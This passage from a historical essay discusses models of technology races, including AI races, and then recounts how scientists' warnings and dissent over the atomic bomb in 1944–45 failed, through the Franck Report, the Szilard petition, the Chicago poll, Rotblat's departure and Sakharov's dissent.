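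Rivals can also be further ahead than they seem. Before 1949, American officials badly underestimated Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb. Groves thought it might take the Soviets 20 years, and Belfield cites an American estimate of a decade. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date, and the Soviets tested their bomb the following month. Belfield chose cases in which people overestimated a rival (including Soviet officials who thought the United States had kept its biological weapons) as a warning, and did not try to count how often each kind of error occurs, so these cases do not show that rivals are usually further behind than they seem. One reason to expect overestimates is that a frightening rival helps armed services and contractors get money, but nobody seems to have systematically counted both kinds of error.

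### Models of a race

Even when a race is real, the people in it have to decide how much risk to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for AI, but the model can describe any technology race whose winner gains a great deal and might also cause a disaster for everyone.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

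Suppose two teams can see each other's capability and one leads by Δ. The weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It gains from doing so unless the leader has already cut its own safety to Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the leader cuts its safety to that level. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can take every precaution.

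If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. A disaster is then likely only when both teams are weak, since otherwise a strong, careful team wins. If teams do not know even their own capability, no team has a particular reason to gamble, and the race is safest. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
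|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's progress raises the risk in the first two rows but lowers it in the last, where enmity is moderate and the teams differ less in capability. Less enmity always makes the race safer.

In this model the team with the higher score is certain to win, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states again trade safety against performance, but the state with the higher score is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

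probability that state 1 wins = exp(m × score 1) / [exp(m × score 1) + exp(m × score 2)].

A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 99 per cent when m is 50. When m is low, cutting corners gains a state very little, so both states are careful.

Learning a rival's position can lead states to relax if they discover they are far apart, but states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the corner-cutting effect is stronger only when decisiveness, m, is high. In one illustration, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer below that. They also find that races become more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, for example because both sides run risky tests.

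A larger gap can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a related model in which a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But if the two states in the model are bitter enemies, a larger gap increases the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of a race with private information, in which the United States took risks because it thought it was behind. The example fits only loosely, because in their model states cannot bluff and they know the range of a rival's possible capabilities, even if they don't know the actual one. Khrushchev did bluff, and his boasts worked because American officials were wrong about what the Soviets were likely to have.

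Neither model fits the atomic race after 1942, because both assume that every player is racing. The nearest equivalent in them is a leader that can see its rival is far behind and so has no reason to cut corners. American officials were almost in that position by the end of 1944, but they kept up their pace because they now wanted to finish the bomb before the war ended.

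## Early warnings and why they failed to change policy

In 1944 and 1945, some of the scientists who had feared a German bomb began to fear an arms race with the Soviet Union instead. They tried to warn Roosevelt, Churchill and other officials before the United States dropped an atomic bomb. A warning differs from a forecast or a protest because it reaches someone who can act on the danger while there is still a choice to make. The H. G. Wells novel that Szilard read in 1932 was a forecast, since Wells wrote it for the general public. The church groups that condemned the bombing of Hiroshima were protesting, because the decision had already been made. Five documents from the history of the atomic bomb are the obvious candidates for early warnings, but not all of them meet this definition.

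### A warning that led to a bomb

Frisch and Peierls gave their memorandum to Britain's Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Warfare in March 1940, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Seeing a Super-Bomb* (2013). In the non-technical part of the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they wrote that the wind would spread radioactive material that would kill large numbers of civilians, which might make the bomb "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They had no evidence of a German project, but since the theory was all in print, they thought Britain should start building its own bomb at once as a counter-threat, even if it never meant to attack with it.

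They also suggested what British intelligence should look for, such as German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method. They wanted the memorandum kept secret in case a rumour gave a German scientist the idea.

The British government acted on the warning in the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. The Bodleian Libraries' archive entry, *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, credits it with a role in the creation of the MAUD committee, Tube Alloys and the Manhattan Project. But the memorandum greatly underestimated how hard a bomb would be to build. Frisch and Peierls thought that a bomb needed only about a pound of uranium-235, that separating enough might take several months, and that the plant could be small enough not to attract attention.

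### Bohr, Roosevelt and Churchill

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied project. According to Atomic Archive, he was aware that the Soviets had known about the Manhattan Project since 1942, and he was sure they would do everything they could to catch up. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell other countries, including the Soviet Union, about the bomb as a first step towards international control.

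*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates Bohr's meeting with Churchill to May 1944 and his meeting with Roosevelt to August. Byers puts them in the opposite order, but Vannevar Bush wrote that September that Roosevelt had seen Bohr within the past few weeks, which fits August better. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, while Churchill was angry. On 19 September the two leaders signed *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which rejected telling the world about the bomb in order to reach an agreement on controlling it. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

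Three days later Roosevelt called Bush to the White House. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), Bush describes the president as very worried about security. Roosevelt wanted to know whether anyone had checked that Bohr was trustworthy, and how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court judge who had arranged Roosevelt's meeting with Bohr, knew about the project. Bush thought Bohr wanted to reveal the bomb immediately, use it to threaten Germany, and have Britain and America control it after the war. Bohr had proposed nearly the opposite for postwar control.

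The misunderstanding was unlucky, because Bush worried about the same danger. Three days after the meeting, Bush (1944) wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that if Britain and America kept the bomb to themselves, the Soviet Union might make "extraordinary efforts" to develop its own in secret, leading to a clash in perhaps 20 years. He thought a full exchange of scientific information among all countries would make a secret race less likely. On 30 September he and James Conant sent Stimson, the Secretary of War, a memorandum about these dangers. According to OSTI, they proposed an international organisation whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

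### Two warnings from Chicago

By 1944 the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had worked out how to make plutonium, had solved its main problems, and its scientists began to discuss what would happen after the war. That November, a committee led by Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, completed a report called "Prospectus on Nucleonics" for Arthur Compton, the laboratory's head. "Nucleonics" was a new word for nuclear science and its uses. The Jeffries Report, as it is also known, was mostly about peacetime research and industry, but it also warned of a nuclear arms race and called for international control. It had little visible effect. The warning came early enough, but it went to Compton, who could not make foreign policy.

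In the spring of 1945 Szilard tried to reach the president with a memorandum arguing that atomic bombs might leave the United States worse off, because using them would start a race with the Soviet Union. He also argued that the country's cities were easy targets, since an enemy could smuggle bombs in along the long coastline, drive them into the cities by truck and set them off later. Einstein agreed to help him get an appointment, but secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling him what the memorandum was about. When Einstein (1945) wrote to the president on 25 March in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR*, he therefore had to recommend that the president hear Szilard's warning without knowing what it was.

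Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Byers dates Szilard's memorandum, *Atomic bombs and the postwar position of the United States in the world* (1945), to March, but the archive that holds it gives 15 April. Szilard meant it for Roosevelt, so the later date is probably that of a copy.

In late May the White House sent Szilard to James Byrnes, President Truman's choice for next secretary of state. Szilard had finally reached someone who could act, but Byrnes disagreed with him about how the bomb would affect the Soviets. By Szilard's account, Byrnes was worried about the Soviet occupation of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought the American bomb would make the Soviets "more manageable".

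### The Franck Report

A few days later seven members of the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, began writing a longer warning. James Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize in physics, chaired the group, and Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist, did most of the drafting. In *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) first considered how the United States might stay safe without an international agreement. They thought secrecy would work for only a few years, since Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. They also thought the United States could not buy up all the uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and very probably had some. Having more bombs than a rival might be dangerous, since a country that feared being outgunned would be tempted to attack first. Without an agreement, the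 only protection they could think of was to spread American industry and city-dwellers so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking.

Their advice about Japan depended on whether international control was achievable. If it was, they argued, a surprise attack could ruin the chance of achieving it, because other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. They recommended that the United States instead show the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

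Franck and colleagues thought that if international control was unlikely, it might be better to avoid even a demonstration. Rivals would then start later, and the United States could use the time to build a large stockpile, which they expected to take five or six years. They made an exception if the public would not pay for more research without a demonstration, because the country might then lose its lead by waiting.

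This second argument assumed that rivals would join the race reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork. That was a serious weakness because Fuchs and Hall were already telling Moscow how the bomb worked, though those who made the argument could not have known this.

### What happened to it in Washington

Stimson had set up the Interim Committee in early May, without Congress's knowledge, to advise Truman on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy. Its members included Bush, Conant, Byrnes and Karl Compton. A Scientific Panel of four leading project scientists advised the committee: Arthur Compton (Karl's brother), Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi.

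Over lunch on 31 May, the committee had discussed and rejected Lawrence's suggestion of a demonstration. According to Atomic Archive, the objections were that the bomb might not go off, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. Members agreed that the best target would be an important war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses", according to the summary in Burr (2005), *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. On 1 June, ten days before the date on the Franck Report, they followed Byrnes's suggestion and advised using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible.

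Arthur Compton briefed his Chicago staff on 2 June, but accounts differ on what he told them. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he reported the committee's conclusions. Byers thinks he did not mention that the committee would advise immediate use. The Franck Report itself calls a surprise attack "one possible way" to reveal the bomb, which fits Byers's version a little better. If Byers is right, the scientists did not know that the committee had already made the recommendation they were arguing against.

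Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with one of Stimson's assistants. In a covering memo, Compton criticised the report for not mentioning that the bomb would probably save many lives, or that unless it was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what another might bring.

Compton's first criticism, that the report ignored the saving of American lives, was wrong. Franck and colleagues had mentioned it and argued that other considerations might outweigh it. Compton's second criticism, about warning the world, had more merit. Franck's group thought a demonstration would provide that warning, but did not consider whether an explosion in a desert would be as convincing as a ruined city. Byers believes Compton wanted to blunt the report's effect, because Compton assured Stimson that the Scientific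 Panel would deal with it in a few days. Burr reads Compton's memo more generously, as raising doubts but still urging Stimson to study the report.

The panel answered on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel acknowledged that fellow scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon. Others wanted to use it to save American lives, and cared more about preventing war than about banning one kind of bomb. The panel was closer to the second group. It could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but it recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. It also said that scientists had no special competence in the political and military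 problems the bomb had raised.

On 21 June the Interim Committee repeated its earlier advice, but it also recommended that Truman mention the weapon to Stalin at their coming conference. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Ralph Bard, the Navy's member of the committee, disagreed with his colleagues on 27 June and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan.

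The Nuclear Museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report, but his assistant George Harrison sent him a summary of its main arguments on 26 June. Stimson could therefore consider the objections, though they reached him late and second-hand. The scientists heard nothing back, which Rabinowitch later compared to being surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall", and in July Szilard turned to a petition.

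The public first saw the report in May 1946, with parts missing. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report*, found that Army censors had removed several passages that contained no technical secrets, including the one about a surprise attack ruining the chances of an agreement. They blacked out another sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only in 2014, from the original. It appears to say that using the bomb early and without notice might "cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany".

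### How good the predictions were

The most precise predictions concerned how long other countries would take to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

| Who | When | Estimate | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Soviet bomb in three or four years | 1947–48 |
| Interim Committee | June 1945 | American lead of three to ten years in production plants | 1948–55 |
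| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Others overcome the head start three or four years after the first use or demonstration | 1948–49 |
| Groves | 1945 | Soviet bomb in about 20 years | about 1965 |

The Franck Report was almost exactly right about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Bush and Conant's estimate was slightly too early, although it is closer if counted from the first American test. Groves was wrong by about 16 years.

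Groves knew well how hard the bomb had been to build, but he seems to have relied too heavily on controlling the materials. Wellerstein writes that Groves considered control of uranium and thorium ore even more important than secrecy for keeping an American monopoly. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, but for much less time than Groves's estimate required.

Franck's group also expected other countries to need eight to ten years to catch up with the United States. In 1955 the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb comparable to the American ones, so in that sense the estimate was good, but the United States still had many times more bombs.

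The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of a bomb. Stalin did expand the Soviet project immediately after Hiroshima. Following the report's advice to demonstrate the bomb on a desert island might not have prevented this, because Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943 and a demonstration would also have shown Stalin that the weapon worked. The bombing of Japan may have damaged trust, as the report predicted, but nobody can say how much trust there would have been otherwise.

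They expected secrecy to fail because other scientists would repeat the American work, and because people leaving the project would move to various universities, where secrets would be hard to keep. It failed about as quickly as they expected, partly because of spies, whom they had not mentioned.

Other fears have not come true. Nobody has smuggled an atomic bomb into an American city, as Szilard feared someone would, and no small group has built one, which Stimson thought might become possible.

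Nobody could have predicted from physics alone which government would make the industrial effort to build a bomb. Franck and colleagues were right about the Soviet Union, but Arthur Compton had reasoned in much the same way about German scientists in 1942 and been wrong. The successful predictions therefore don't show that officials should simply have trusted the physicists.

### Why the warnings failed

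The Franck Report came too late to influence the Interim Committee's first recommendation. But the committee reconsidered the matter on 21 June, more than six weeks before Hiroshima, and gave the same advice. Bohr had also failed to persuade Churchill over a year before the bombing, so lateness cannot be the main reason the warnings failed.

Access to leaders mattered more. Franck could not get past Stimson's staff, and Szilard got only one unsympathetic hearing, after Einstein's help, Roosevelt's death and a referral. Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill, but came away under suspicion. Even cabinet members found it hard to get Roosevelt's attention. When Bush complained that the president was making atomic policy with Churchill without consulting American advisers, Stimson was very pessimistic about getting Roosevelt to listen long enough to understand the problem.

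Secrecy made it hard for people with similar views to find one another. Bohr and Bush might have been powerful allies, but Bush knew Bohr's ideas only in a garbled form. According to Byers, younger scientists in Chicago did not know that Franck and Szilard were already discussing the same questions, and the Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. Einstein suggested to Bohr that they themselves contact leading scientists in other countries, but Bohr thought they should obey the wartime rules. Officials also tended to treat a warning as a possible leak. In a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush reported that he and Groves had discussed Bohr's contacts at some length as a security matter, although both thought Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work.

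Disagreement among the scientists made the warnings easier to set aside. Stimson could point to four eminent physicists who saw no alternative to using the bomb. But the committee had decided before the panel wrote its answer, so agreement among the scientists might not have changed the outcome. Byrnes, at least, gave scientific eminence little weight in diplomacy. According to a State Department record, he said in October 1945 that he admired Oppenheimer's scientific work but did not believe Oppenheimer knew the facts of international affairs.

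The best-supported explanation is that senior officials understood the main danger but disagreed with the scientists about what to do. On 25 April 1945, before the Franck committee existed, Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman that the American monopoly would not last. He warned that a small nation might one day build a bomb in secret and conquer a much larger one within days, and that "civilization might be completely destroyed". He added that controlling the weapon would require inspection rights beyond any that governments had considered. Little in Bohr's or Franck's warnings about the danger itself would have surprised him.

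But Stimson also thought the bomb would give Washington an advantage over Moscow. In May he called it a "royal straight flush" and thought it might be the "master card" in American diplomacy. Burr notes the historian Martin Sherwin's argument that Truman's advisers and the Franck committee both expected an atomic attack to shock the Soviets. The advisers thought the shock would make Stalin more cooperative, while the scientists thought it would make him build faster.

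They may also have disagreed about how long the advantage would last. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead. That policy is more attractive if the lead will last 20 years rather than four. The Interim Committee's range of three to ten years was compatible with both views, and most of its members wanted to protect the monopoly for the time being. They generally supported the scientists' long-term aim of international agreements with inspections, but they wanted to use the bomb first and negotiate afterwards.

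The scientists also asked governments for very different things. Frisch and Peierls asked a government at war to start making a weapon, which it could do in secret and alone. Bohr and Franck asked governments to give up an advantage before they knew whether the Soviet Union would give anything in return. Officials could accept everything the scientists said about the danger and still consider that concession too great.

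## Dissent inside secret programmes

After Franck's report got no response from Stimson's office, Szilard, who had been telling officials that bombing Japan would be unwise, asked his colleagues to sign a petition saying it would be morally wrong. People inside a secret programme can also oppose it by arguing through official channels, as Bohr and the Franck committee did, refusing to take part, resigning, or disclosing what they know to outsiders.

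In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided responses to a failing organisation into leaving it (exit) and trying to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more time to try to change it. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers pay more attention to a critic they might lose. Arguments, petitions and disclosure to outsiders are forms of voice, while refusals and resignations are forms of exit.

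Secrecy makes resignation, internal criticism and disclosure harder and less effective. A scientist who resigns from an ordinary company can say why, and colleagues and journalists may draw conclusions. Someone who leaves a secret laboratory may have to invent a reason, so nobody else learns that there was anything to object to. Critics who stay can speak only to people with clearance, usually through the managers they are criticising. Disclosure reaches a bigger audience, but it can help a rival and put the speaker in prison. Whistleblower laws, including new ones for AI companies, protect people from punishment for some disclosures.

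Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose products affect everyone. An official who resigns over a war still lives in a country at war, and can easily decide that staying would do more good. Hirschman thought American officials who disliked the Vietnam War had delayed resigning for this sort of reason.

### The Szilard petition

In the early summer of 1945 the Army suddenly banned telephone calls to Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge. According to *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, a chemist who worked at Oak Ridge, Szilard concluded that a test was near. He also concluded that he could no longer talk the government out of bombing Japanese cities, but he drafted a petition anyway.

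In the first draft of *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, Szilard (1945) described atomic bombs as "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He added that American planes were already attacking Japanese cities with methods Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. He asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war.

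The next day Szilard sent copies of the petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) admitted that the petition had little chance of changing anything, but thought it important for many scientists to go on record against the bombing on moral grounds. He wrote that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, although protesters in Germany had risked their lives, while the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. He also thought secrecy gave the scientists a reason to speak, because the public did not know there was a choice to make and only the people working on the bomb could give an opinion.

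Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed this draft. Szilard then softened it to attract more signatures. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard 1945), he dropped the comparison with German bombing and the phrase about annihilating cities. The signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities and decide for himself. They warned that a nation that set the precedent might open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". They also argued that the American lead obliged the country to show restraint, and that failing to do so would make the new weapons harder to bring under control later.

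Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the softer version, only eleven more than had signed the earlier one. They ranged from Wigner and the director of the biology division to junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. Only two of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report signed, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a doctor.

Wigner took a copy to Oak Ridge. Gest found that at least 67 people there signed a different text, which recommended describing and demonstrating the bomb before using it without restriction. Another 18 people signed a petition dated 13 July, which brings the total to about 155. Officers at Oak Ridge stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that the project had a usable bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Compartmentalisation also limited how many people knew enough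 to sign.

Szilard relied on Edward Teller to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, but Teller never did. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it, and that he was ashamed of having listened. But at the time, Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, told Szilard that he was not convinced by the objections, and that the accident of having built the bomb gave scientists no right to a say in its use. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, found that Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter, with a note that he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views. Teller may have been repeating arguments he had just heard, but nothing in the letter suggests that he had wanted to sign the petition.

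### How the petition missed the President

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and on 19 July he gave the petition to Arthur Compton. He asked that only the person who opened the President's mail open the envelope. Compton passed the petition to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves. On 25 July Nichols sent it to Groves with several other papers and recommended forwarding everything to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would help keep scientists with political ideas in their proper channels.

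Groves's office delivered the papers to Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still in Europe. Stimson had probably returned by then, but his assistant George Harrison put the petition in the secret file, and Gest found no record that Stimson or Truman ever commented on it. In May 1946 Gordon Arneson, an Army captain who had kept records of the Interim Committee's meetings, wrote that the petition was not sent on because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the President was abroad. The panel was a poor substitute for the petition, since its four members had recommended what the petitioners opposed. Arneson also described the petition as urging the government not to use the bomb in the present war, which fits Szilard's first draft better than his final one.

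Delivering the petition promptly might not have changed much. The order to bomb Japan went to the Air Force on 25 July. The next day the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which the Japanese government dismissed. Truman could have argued that this met the petitioners' main condition, though they could have replied that the terms weren't detailed enough because they left out the future of the emperor, which mattered greatly to Japan's leaders.

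Groves had meanwhile been looking for evidence against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser and Szilard's former employer at Oxford, to ask what the two had discussed in Washington in 1943. Dannen explains in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1995) that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had mentioned secret information. Cherwell replied that Szilard had refused to discuss technical matters and that "his security was good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had mostly worried about how to prevent an arms race.

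When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had his staff mark it Secret. Szilard asked why, since it contained no secrets. An officer replied, in a letter also stamped Secret, that readers might conclude that dissension had slowed the work. The government did not declassify the petition until 1958.

### The Chicago poll

In July 1945 Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to poll its scientists. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) says he gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to people in their groups one at a time. Each person then put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. The vote probably took place on Thursday 12 July, four days before the Trinity test.

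Daniels estimated that the 150 people who voted were about two-thirds of the academic staff, not counting two groups he did not poll. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog, reports that about 250 people were asked, which would make the turnout 60 per cent.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
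| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

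Nichols added the 15 and 46 per cent and reported that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Gest instead adds the 46 and 26 per cent to get 72 per cent in favour of a demonstration and another chance to surrender. One could equally say that 87 per cent accepted full military use at some stage, or that 83 per cent wanted some kind of demonstration.

All four sums are correct. The 69 votes for a "military demonstration in Japan" are the hardest to interpret, because Daniels did not define the phrase. Some voters may have pictured an attack on a naval base and others an explosion over empty land. Since full use was supposed to come later, it is hard to count these people as supporters of destroying Hiroshima without warning. Only 15 per cent clearly allowed for that. But only 13 per cent opposed all military use during the war, so the poll does not show that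 the laboratory rejected the bomb either. Nor does it measure support for Szilard's petition, because none of the options included publishing the surrender terms.

### Rotblat's departure

A few leading physicists refused to join the bomb project, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*. Joseph Rotblat told the National Security Archive that he thought of an atomic bomb in February 1939 but tried to put it out of his mind, because he believed scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But he feared that German scientists might not share his scruples.

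Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British mission. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but he felt that this aim betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day in the war against Germany. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave.

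The head of security at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy. According to the file, he was planning to fly to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented some of the conversations they reported, and the security chief conceded that the file was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and nobody ever found it.

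The story became public only when Rotblat (1985) published *Leaving the bomb project*, in which he warned that he had left out personal matters that were not unimportant. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that Rotblat's superiors partly pushed him out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the British side wanted to visit Joliot-Curie, by then a known communist. Chadwick could reduce the friction by removing people who were not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also finds that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version, but no less noble.

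These accounts are compatible. Rotblat could have wanted to leave for moral reasons at a time when it suited Chadwick to let him go. Groves's remark at dinner was probably not the main reason he left, since he stayed for about eight more months. In Hirschman's terms, Rotblat was allowed to exit only if he gave up his voice, so his colleagues did not know about his example and could hardly follow it.

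### Why most people stayed

Rotblat's colleagues gave him several reasons for staying on the project. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and planned to debate the bomb's use after the test. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work, though he may have judged them harshly because he had left. Teller's letter supports the point about curiosity, since he admitted that he worked on the bomb because the problems interested him.

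Another common explanation is that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for a petition to stop it, and Gest agrees with the historian Barton Bernstein on this. But this mostly describes what happened without explaining it. A more testable version is that people at Los Alamos were too busy to stop and think. Byers contrasts their race to finish the bomb with the slower pace in Chicago, where the main work was finished and organised dissent began. Workload cannot explain the whole difference, though, because Chicago also had Szilard and Franck, while Oppenheimer discouraged the petition at Los Alamos. Soldiers assigned to the laboratories had no right to resign in any case, although at least two signed the Chicago petition.

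Trust in leaders also mattered. Compton once asked Groves whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves said that mankind came first, but challenged Compton to name an agency that could do more for it than the United States. Compton told the story as evidence of Groves's patriotism. Oppenheimer told Teller that scientists knew too little about politics to apply political pressure. The argument was awkward coming from him, because he sat on the panel that had just advised the government to use the bomb.

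The argument still has some force. Newman (2003), in *Moral Judgments and Wars of the Twentieth Century*, calls it arrogant of Szilard to claim, in the letter he took to Byrnes, that only scientists working on the bomb could judge the situation it would create. That criticism does not really apply to the petition, because Szilard's cover letter asked the scientists to speak as citizens who happened to know about the bomb, which required no expertise in diplomacy.

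Teller also hoped that the bomb would frighten the world into peace. He doubted that any agreement could outlaw a single weapon, so he thought the only hope was to convince people that the next war would be fatal, and for this "actual combat use might even be the best thing". An article in the University of Chicago Magazine mentions a similar fear that a demonstration would not convince Americans of the danger. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which gives some support to Teller's view. But an arms race followed, and nobody can say whether a demonstration would have had the same effect. In old age Teller thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo. Wellerstein points out that they had done no technical work on a demonstration when officials rejected the idea.

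Others stayed because they thought protest was futile. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea of the petition but felt the military had decided long before to use the bomb.

### Sakharov's path to public criticism

Andrei Sakharov began work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948 and became one of its main designers. Like many of his American counterparts, he believed the world would be safer if neither side had a monopoly. His doubts grew over two decades, and in that time he tried almost every form of dissent.

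In November 1955, the test of a bomb Sakharov had helped to design killed a soldier and a small girl. At the banquet afterwards, he proposed a toast that such bombs would explode successfully over test sites but never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the senior officer present, answered with a coarse joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should build the weapons and leave their use to others.

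Sakharov next tried technical argument, publishing an estimate in 1958 that fallout from each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would harm about 10,000 people over thousands of years. The Soviet government let him publish because it was campaigning for a test ban. When Khrushchev decided to resume testing in 1961, Sakharov passed him a note objecting, and Khrushchev publicly told him to leave politics to politicians. Sakharov went back to work and helped design the enormous bomb that the Soviets exploded that October. A year later he tried and failed to stop a test he considered a needless duplicate of another.

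He had more success promoting a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, which avoided the dispute over how to detect underground tests. He urged it on the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1963. He may have helped, but the Americans had already proposed such a ban, so it is hard to give him much of the credit.

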